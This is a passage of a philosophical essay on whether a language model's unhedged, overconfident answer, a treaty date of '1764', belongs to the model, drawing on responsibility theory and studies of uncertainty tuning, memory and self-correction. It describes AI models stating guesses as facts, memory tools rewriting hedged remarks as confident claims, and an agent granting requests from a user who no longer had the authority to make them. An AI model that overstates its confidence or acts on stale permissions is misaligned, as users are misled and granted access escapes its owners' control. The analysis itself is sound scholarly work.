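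A model's apology isn't enough to show what it values. A tester could also show it pairs of unattributed answers, one unhedged and one suitably hedged, and ask which it would rather send. She could also have it write instructions for another assistant at a library's reference desk. If the model praises hedging when challenged but chooses the unhedged answers when it doesn't know who wrote them, its apology doesn't express its values, and Watson's early view gives no reason to say the overconfidence is not the model's own.

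The same training could produce both a model's habit of answering without hedging and its disapproval of that habit. Critics of Frankfurt imagine a similar case, a willing addict whose willingness is itself an effect of the drug. Frankfurt doesn't think such origins matter, but anyone who does will doubt that the disapproval is more the model's own than the habit is.

### When being open to challenge is enough

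Angela Smith reaches the opposite verdict. She holds that a state is attributable to a person if it is the kind of state that responds to their judgment, so that it makes sense in principle to ask them to justify it. The person need not have chosen or controlled it. Her best-known example is forgetting a close friend's birthday. She never decided to forget, but the lapse seems to reflect how much the friend matters to her, so the friend can reasonably ask for an explanation.

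A state can pass this test even if the person rejects it. A manager might sincerely say that her new colleague is competent but keep rechecking his work. He can reasonably ask, "What makes you think I'll get it wrong?" If she answers that she doesn't think so and wishes she could stop, she is still open to criticism, because her distrust ought to depend on what she judges to be true. On Frankfurt's view, her wish to stop is a reason to call the distrust alien to her, whereas on Smith's it shows only that she is at odds with herself.

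So being open to challenge supports ownership on Smith's account, and a successful correction is evidence of that openness. When the user asks how sure the model is and the model adjusts its claim to the support it has, its confident wording seems to depend on judgment. That makes it look less like a rendering fault that prints every "7" as "1", which no question about the treaty would fix. But a model that softened every claim whenever anyone objected would give us little reason to think its wording depended on any judgment.

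Smith's account makes it harder to escape criticism. This is appealing because if rejecting a habit were enough to make it alien, people could shed their faults by regretting them. But it is also the account's main difficulty. Smith's test applies to kinds of state, so it attributes a phobia even to someone who has spent years trying to reason himself out of it, because fear is the kind of state that should depend on judgments about danger, even if his doesn't. A defender can accept this and say that blaming him would be cruel. That seems a reasonable way to treat him, but it means that a state can be attributable to someone without our having much to hold against him, and the same would be true of a model.

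### Correcting an answer and rejecting a habit

The treaty exchange therefore supports opposite conclusions. Frankfurt and the early Watson would ask whether the model sides with its flat answer, and "I overstated that" suggests that it doesn't. Smith would ask whether the model can sensibly be challenged to defend that answer, and the same reply suggests that it can. More data about the exchange wouldn't settle the disagreement, which is about what ownership is.

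But the exchange doesn't provide enough evidence to conclude that the model has disowned its overconfidence. Even "I overstated that" is a criticism of only one answer. The attitude that could make the habit foreign to the model is "I state guesses as facts, and I would rather not". Similarly, a doctor who changes one prescription after a pharmacist calls may be happy with how she generally prescribes.

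The treaty model might even defend its habit if asked. It could say that most users want a short answer, that constant hedging is tiresome, and that it should have made an exception here. It would then regret one result of a policy it endorses, and on Frankfurt's view the policy would be fully its own. It could instead condemn the policy in general terms. But Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's account of its own tendencies mostly describes how AI systems tend to behave, so condemning overconfident chatbots in general would not yet amount to rejecting its own overconfidence.

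Rejecting a habit should also affect what the agent does. The unwilling addict shows that he is unwilling by fighting his craving. A model could similarly show that it rejects its default by hedging the next doubtful date unprompted, or by choosing the hedged answer when it judges blind. Without such signs, a bare "about 50%" is no reason, on Frankfurt's and Watson's accounts, to call the default less the model's own. On Smith's account, it is still a modest reason to attribute the default to the model, if the correction tracked the model's doubt.

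## Asking why the default returns and who could change it

The day after the treaty model says "about 50%", it again answers "1764" with no hedge, because the new conversation started with the same weights and without the text of the correction. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory, points out that models don't retain corrections from earlier conversations unless someone reintroduces them. If a person went straight back to a habit she had just criticised, we might suspect that she hadn't meant the criticism or that the habit was too strong for her, but we don't need either suspicion to explain the model's behaviour.

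Nothing from the first conversation reached the second, so the model hasn't relapsed. The default's return is poor evidence that the correction was insincere, but it raises the question of who could have changed the default.

### Whether a correction lasts within a conversation

The correction stays in the model's context until the conversation ends and could affect later answers. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) examined 81 wrong trivia answers that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had repeated when asked again. Continuing to ask, up to the fifth turn, fixed two of them, and starting a fresh chat fixed none. Supplying the correct answer fixed between 75% and 95%, depending on the phrasing.

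When Tran let the model abstain, it abstained on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly twice. Some of its caution tracked its errors, but much of it was closer to abstaining regardless of whether it knew the answer.

The model's stated confidence also fell as the conversation went on, even when its accuracy stayed the same or rose. Low confidence at the fifth turn might therefore be due to the number of turns rather than any weakness in the answer. Tran found this mostly in Qwen2.5-7B, so it may not be true of larger models. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) proposes measuring calibration error separately at each turn, which would show whether a correction lasts, fades or overshoots.

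A model that says "I overstated that" may not change its later behaviour. In the coding tasks of *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), models acknowledged 93.5% of corrections but revised their behaviour after 86.4%. In the writing tasks, they acknowledged fewer corrections (84.0%) than they acted on (94.3%).

### What memory changes

Many chat products can carry information from one conversation to the next. In the usual design, described in *PersistBench* (2026), the product extracts short statements about the user and places them in the model's context when a new conversation starts, without changing the model's weights. ChatGPT may extract these statements during the conversation, and Claude may extract them at the end.

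Suppose the treaty conversation leaves the note "wants to know when a date is doubtful". The model may hedge the next day, but its default hasn't changed, because the note is a standing request to mention uncertainty. The model would still give unhedged answers to users without such a note.

The survey *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) describes another kind of system, which saves users' corrections of a model's mistaken beliefs and retrieves them as context for new questions. This could stop the model from repeating the wrong date 1764 without making it any more careful about other obscure dates.

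Memory can also make overconfidence worse. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, that turn conversations into lists of facts. In one test, both rewrote every hedged remark as a confident statement, while a system that stored the original wording rewrote none.

This happened without anyone trying to deceive the system. In one set of conversations, someone mentioned early on that a colleague called Alice was an administrator, but she later lost that role. If the conversation included the correction, both products stored it, and an agent using the memory granted none of the requests that Alice was no longer entitled to make. If the change happened outside the conversation, the products kept the old claim without qualification, and the agent granted 69% of those requests with one product and 75% with the other. Kwon built these cases by hand,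 with only 16 requests per condition, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. But a memory feature meant to preserve the treaty model's doubt could turn "possibly 1764" into "the treaty was signed in 1764" by the next day.

Some agents write notes that they read again later. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) found that editing these notes worked better than taking a claim back in conversation. Two turns of editing reduced later failures from 35.3% to 29.9% in one agent and from 36.5% to 30.9% in another. However, about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after editing.

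These experiments followed facts and claims from one session to the next. To test whether corrected *confidence* persists, a tester could get the "about 50%" answer with memory switched on, then open a new conversation and ask about the same treaty, several other obscure treaties and the capital of France. If the model hedges only on the original date, it has remembered one answer. If it hedges on all the doubtful dates but still answers "Paris" confidently, the correction has affected something more like a habit, at least for that user.

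### A fair opportunity to reform

The philosophers David Brink and Dana Nelkin hold that blame is fair only if the agent had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. That opportunity requires *normative competence*, the ability to recognise reasons and act on them, and *situational control*, circumstances that leave the agent free to use that ability. Someone acting under a serious threat may have the competence but not the control. Their account concerns wrongdoing, but it applies naturally to habits too. Keeping a bad habit is a further fault only if the agent had a fair opportunity to reform it.

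Imagine a man who can't form new memories and who interrupts people. Whenever someone points out that he's interrupting, he apologises and lets the others finish. The next morning he interrupts again. It would be unfair to complain that he never learns, but we could still think he should have waited his turn this morning, because he can notice that someone else is speaking.

Similarly, the model's failure to hedge today's answer is different from its failure to reform the habit. Whether it had a fair opportunity to hedge depends partly on what it can do when nobody mentions confidence. The invented any-cue model has much of the relevant competence, and the instruction-only model probably has too little. A fair opportunity also depends on situational control. If a company's system prompt says "never add caveats", the model is a bit like an employee whose manager has forbidden her to mention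 doubts.

The model's opportunity to reform is much worse. To reform a habit, an agent needs evidence that it has the habit, a means of changing it, and a way of making the change last. An ordinary chatbot can get some evidence from a user's challenge, but nothing it does in that conversation can affect the next. Even a model with perfect normative competence would be in this position. So the default's return the next day isn't a second fault. But if we consider how often a mechanism responds to reasons over time, as Vincent does, the repetition still counts against the mechanism's responsiveness.

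Within the same conversation, however, the model has the evidence of its overconfidence available and needs no memory to act on it. If it admits it was too confident about the treaty's date and then states another doubtful date without hedging, that repetition is easier to hold against it than one the next day.

An agent that keeps its own notes also has some opportunity to reform. It could write "I often state obscure dates too firmly, so check them and mention any doubt". A generic belief that AI models overstate things is enough to justify this note, so the agent could write it even if, as Blandfort and Pawar found, models describe themselves in generic terms. If the agent had seen several such errors and could edit its notes but never did, we could reasonably call this a failure to reform, though only in the conversations where it reads those notes.

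All this concerns accountability. The man who interrupts may have had no chance to change, but his interruptions may still show that he is impatient. Likewise, even if the model had no chance to change, its flat answers may or may not express something about it.

### The closest human parallel

*Implicit biases* are automatic associations, such as a negative association with a social group, that can influence people's judgments without their awareness. They are a useful comparison because people can't get rid of them just by deciding to, but can sometimes manage them indirectly. *Responsibility for implicit bias* (Holroyd, Scaife and Stafford, 2017) describes Professor P, who sincerely believes in treating her students equally but marks black students' work slightly less enthusiastically than equally good work by other students. Her considered view conflicts with her automatic judgments,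 somewhat as the treaty model's considered estimate of "about 50%" conflicts with its flat answer of "1764".

An earlier paper with the same title, Holroyd's *Responsibility for Implicit Bias*, separates three things we might blame someone like Professor P for: having a bias, letting it influence one's behaviour, and responding badly to the knowledge that one is probably biased. For the model, these correspond to having the default, giving today's flat answer, and failing to act after learning of the habit.

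Trying to suppress a bias directly doesn't work well for people. Participants told not to show a bias can manage it for a while, but the bias often returns more strongly once they stop trying. Indirect methods look more promising. A marker can hide students' names, and a hiring panel can agree on its criteria in advance. People can also form plans with a specific trigger, such as "if I see a Muslim name, I will think 'peace'".

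Holroyd argues that indirect control of this kind can be enough for responsibility. We give people credit for playing the piano well, for example, even though they can't do it just by deciding to and have to practise. She also describes control that involves no deliberate strategy. In studies of racial bias, people who cared about fairness for its own sake showed less bias than those who mainly feared disapproval, even when a demanding second task left them little attention for controlling their responses. She concludes that people can be to blame for the influence of a bias they don't know about if they would have shown less of it had they cared more about fairness.

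#### The critics

Jennifer Saul disagrees about people who are unaware of their biases. She holds that we shouldn't blame someone for a bias she doesn't know about and that comes solely from living in a sexist culture, but that we may blame her if she learns that she is probably biased and does nothing. Levy goes further and argues that people like Professor P aren't blameworthy for biased actions, because they aren't suitably aware of what they are doing and their biases don't respond to evidence or fit together with their other attitudes as beliefs do.

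Robin Zheng focuses on repair rather than blame. Professor P should help put things right if her marking has harmed a student, whether or not the marking reflects badly on her. Manuel Vargas worries that our social environment doesn't yet make people sensitive enough to implicit bias for blame to be appropriate. But Natalia Washington and Daniel Kelly argue that people with particular power, such as members of hiring panels, ought to know about the research and take precautions.

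Buckwalter (2018), in *Implicit attitudes and the ability argument*, rejects the argument that people can't be responsible for biased behaviour because they can't control their biases. He cites an analysis of over 300 articles and more than 80,000 participants, which found that implicit attitudes can change, though the effects were small and other research suggests that they may not last. He also argues that even if people can't control an attitude, they may be able to control the behaviour it influences. This logical point is more useful for the treaty case, because a model that can't change its tendency towards flat answers might still have been able to hedge its answer about the treaty.

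#### Where the parallel fails

People manage implicit biases better indirectly than directly. For language models it is closer to the reverse. Some models hedge fairly selectively as soon as someone tells them to, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in a study by Tao and colleagues, but an ordinary chatbot has no long-range control because it can't practise, arrange its surroundings or plan for tomorrow.

Professor P also remembers what she learns, so once a colleague tells her about the research, she can hide the names on every set of essays she marks from then on. If a user tells the model about its overconfidence, the model can use this only until the conversation ends. Other people also control most of its surroundings, since companies write the system prompts and decide whether the product has memory.

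This affects what criticism can achieve. Daphne Brandenburg describes clinicians who hold a patient responsible for throwing a chair although he couldn't control himself at the time. They are asking him to work on his self-control, which he can do, rather than blaming him for the throw. The same request doesn't get a chatbot with fixed weights and no memory to work on its overconfidence. But the developer can act on it and, much like Washington and Kelly's hiring panel, has the power to affect many people and good access to the research.

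### What developers can do

Developers can change the default. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) introduces Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which trains a model to hedge according to its internal confidence.

Eikema and colleagues first sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions about obscure people and works. For each answer, they estimated the model's confidence from how many of the other nine contradicted it, and chose a hedge to match. A confidence between 0.4 and 0.55 became "possible", for example, and anything above 0.9 became "certain". Another language model then worked the hedge into the answer. In the treaty case, the result might be "It is possible that the treaty was signed in 1764." Finally, they trained the original model on these rewritten answers, without ever telling it which answers were correct.

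The researchers tested the models with a prompt that encouraged brevity and didn't mention uncertainty. Training raised the faithfulness score of OLMo2 13B, an open-weight model, from 0.52 to 0.78, while asking the untrained model to express uncertainty had raised it only to 0.58. The improvement carried over to two other question sets, where the trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77. Accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 3.3 percentage points across the three sets. The training took about two and a half hours on a single high-end graphics processor, after a longer stage of preparing the data.

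The trained model used a wide range of phrases, so a blanket hedge can't explain its score of 0.78, even though always saying "about even" could score 0.75. If the model had assigned the same mix of phrases to its answers at random, it would have scored only about 0.63, taking each phrase to mean the middle of its range. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from matching hedges to answers. This is better evidence of tracking than most prompting experiments provide, and it comes from answers the model gave when nobody had asked it to hedge.

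The choice of phrases is less satisfactory. The most common hedge was "impossible", which appeared in about a third of the answers because the method assigns it to any answer with a confidence of 0.1 or less. If the treaty model gave a different year every time, it might say "It is impossible that the treaty was signed in 1764." A reader would take this to mean that 1764 was wrong, when the low confidence would only reflect how much the model's answers varied. "I'm guessing" would be a better phrase for such answers. The scoring doesn't penalise the use of "impossible" here, since it also treats the word as a confidence near zero.

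The method has other limits. Eikema and colleagues tested only short answers and fairly small models, and training a model to report its confidence can't help when the model is consistently wrong. Still, the result makes it harder for a developer to claim that a useful model has to give unhedged answers. If a method that needs few resources works even roughly, the developer, unlike the chatbot, has the opportunity to change the default.

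#### When rewarding repair weakens the first answer

Training a model to correct itself is a different remedy, and it might leave the default unchanged. In *Confident First, Reflective Second*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that answers a question about a video, looks at the video again, and then keeps or changes its answer. Developers often reward such a model for its final answer, which Lin and colleagues argue weakens the pressure to be right the first time.

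Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, ρ the share of wrong ones that the second look repairs, and δ the share of right ones that it spoils. Then

final accuracy = ρ + (1 − ρ − δ)*a*

Suppose the second look corrects half of the wrong answers and spoils a tenth of the right ones. If 60% of first answers are right, final accuracy is 74%. If 70% are right, final accuracy is 78%, so when the developer rewards final accuracy, a ten-point improvement in first answers adds only four points of reward. If the developer instead rewards the *gain* from looking again, better first answers reduce the reward, because the gain falls from 14 points to 8.

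The experiments fit this account, though the effect was mild. Rewarding the final answer, with a bonus for repairs, raised final accuracy from 60.1% to 60.8% on one benchmark and from 57.6% to 61.2% on another. First-answer accuracy barely changed, falling from 60.4% to 60.3% on the first and from 58.3% to 57.9% on the second. Giving the first answer its own credit raised its accuracy on the first benchmark by only 0.7 points. A fuller method, which also kept training on revision from disturbing the first answers, brought it to 64.2%. Lin and colleagues ran each version once, on one underlying model, so small differences could be due to chance.

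In this work, "confidence" means how often the first answer is correct. Extending the argument to *expressed* confidence is conjecture. Suppose a developer trains a model on conversations in which a user always asks "how sure are you?", and scores each conversation only by how it ends. A flat "1764" followed by an honest "about 50%" could then score as well as "possibly 1764" from the start. The better the model became at correcting itself, the less it would gain from wording its first answer carefully. Real users often don't ask, so they would get the flat answer without the correction.

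As far as I know, a model's ability to correct itself later could in principle reduce the training pressure on its first answer. But developers may score every reply separately, which would keep that pressure in place. An experimenter could test the conjecture by training two copies of a model, one scored only on its last reply and the other on every reply, and comparing how they hedge when asked a question without further prompting. If the conjecture held, the model's skill at correction would help explain why training hadn't changed its overconfident default, but the ownership argument depends on a very different relation between the two.

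### Whether design rules out responsibility

If developers can change the default so easily, it may seem to belong to them and not to the model. Hakli and Mäkelä defend a general version of this view in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. They argue that even if engineers could build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values, the robot might not be responsible for what it did, because of how it came to have those capacities.

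Hakli and Mäkelä rely on Mele's story of Beth, whose values seem not to be her own because she was brainwashed, although she now reasons just as another woman, Ann, does. Mele holds that a value or preference isn't authentically an agent's own if the agent can't get rid of it and didn't arrange to be in that position. Hakli and Mäkelä think this describes a robot's basic goals. They think learning doesn't make those goals the robot's own, because a robot needs some built-in goal before it has any motive to learn, and that goal shapes everything it learns. They contrast the robot with a soldier's son who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary, but later rejects that life and becomes a peace activist.

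The default's return seems to support them. The treaty model can criticise a flat answer but can't remove the tendency that produced it, and the model didn't bring about that inability.

But the argument fits language models less well than it fits the robots they describe. They treat the reward that guides a robot's learning as one of its preferences. Developers use rewards to adjust a language model's weights, but that doesn't mean the finished model wants those rewards. A tendency to state answers flatly may not be a preference.

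The argument may also exclude people. Infants don't choose to want food, comfort or approval. They can't get rid of these wants, which influence how they learn. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the *kind* of outside influence matters, not just its presence. But they also say the influence needn't come from another agent, which makes it hard to explain why evolution doesn't compromise us in the same way.

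Other philosophers have replied that designed agents can be responsible on all the mainstream theories of responsibility, although some theories make such agents much harder to design than others. This seems right. On Frankfurt's view, an agent's origins don't matter, so designers would need to give it the right relation between its desires and what it does. If responsibility also depends on an agent's history, the designers might also have to leave it able to examine the values it started with, reject some of them, and keep the results.

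A chatbot with fixed weights and no memory can do at most the first two, and only until the conversation ends. So on historical theories, the treaty model's inability to develop any further is a problem even if being designed is no obstacle in itself. A designed agent that revised its own habits over several years would be in a better position, perhaps closer to the soldier's son than to Beth.

### Dividing responsibility for the treaty answer

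Suppose the user puts 1764 in a book, the date is wrong, and a reader complains. The table shows what each party could have done, assuming the model can be responsible for something.

| | Today's unhedged answer | The habit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Could have hedged, if it does so on similar questions without an instruction | Couldn't have changed it in ordinary chat, but could have written a reminder if it keeps notes |
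| Developer | Could have added a standing instruction to mention doubt | Could have retrained the model |
| User | Could have asked how sure the model was, or checked the date | Could have saved a request for hedges, for her own conversations only |

The developer is most responsible for the model's overconfidence, because it has the evidence and can make a lasting correction. It should also do the most to put things right, in Zheng's sense, even if nobody there was at fault when the model was first trained. It is more to blame if it has measured the overconfidence and left it alone because users prefer definite answers.

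The user's share of the responsibility depends on what she knew. If she heard "about 50%" on Monday and copied an unqualified "1764" into her book on Tuesday, she ignored a warning that a new user never received. But she may have thought that the model remembered Monday's correction. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found prompts that referred to earlier sessions as if the model could see them, including one that asked for a reminder of a system message from an earlier session. The model didn't always point out the mistake. This misconception partly excuses the user, and a developer that knows it is common has a reason to correct it.

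Blaming the developer more doesn't mean blaming the model or the user less, because blame isn't divided from a fixed total. Compensation is, so if the publisher loses £1,000, whatever one party pays reduces what the others owe. But if a doctor prescribes a dangerous combination of drugs and the pharmacist fails to notice, either could have prevented the harm alone, and the pharmacist's mistake doesn't make the doctor's half as bad. Holroyd and colleagues report a similar point by Alex Madva about implicit bias, that we shouldn't treat individual and institutional efforts as competitors, since institutions change only when people in them are motivated to change them.

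One party's conduct can reduce another's blame, but only by affecting what the other knew or could do. If the developer trains the model so heavily against hedging that it can't hedge without an instruction, the model is less to blame. If the model's unhedged wording gives the user good reason to trust the date, she is less to blame for trusting it. A clear warning beside the answer would increase her share of the blame without necessarily reducing the developer's, because the developer could have both added the warning and corrected the model's overconfidence.
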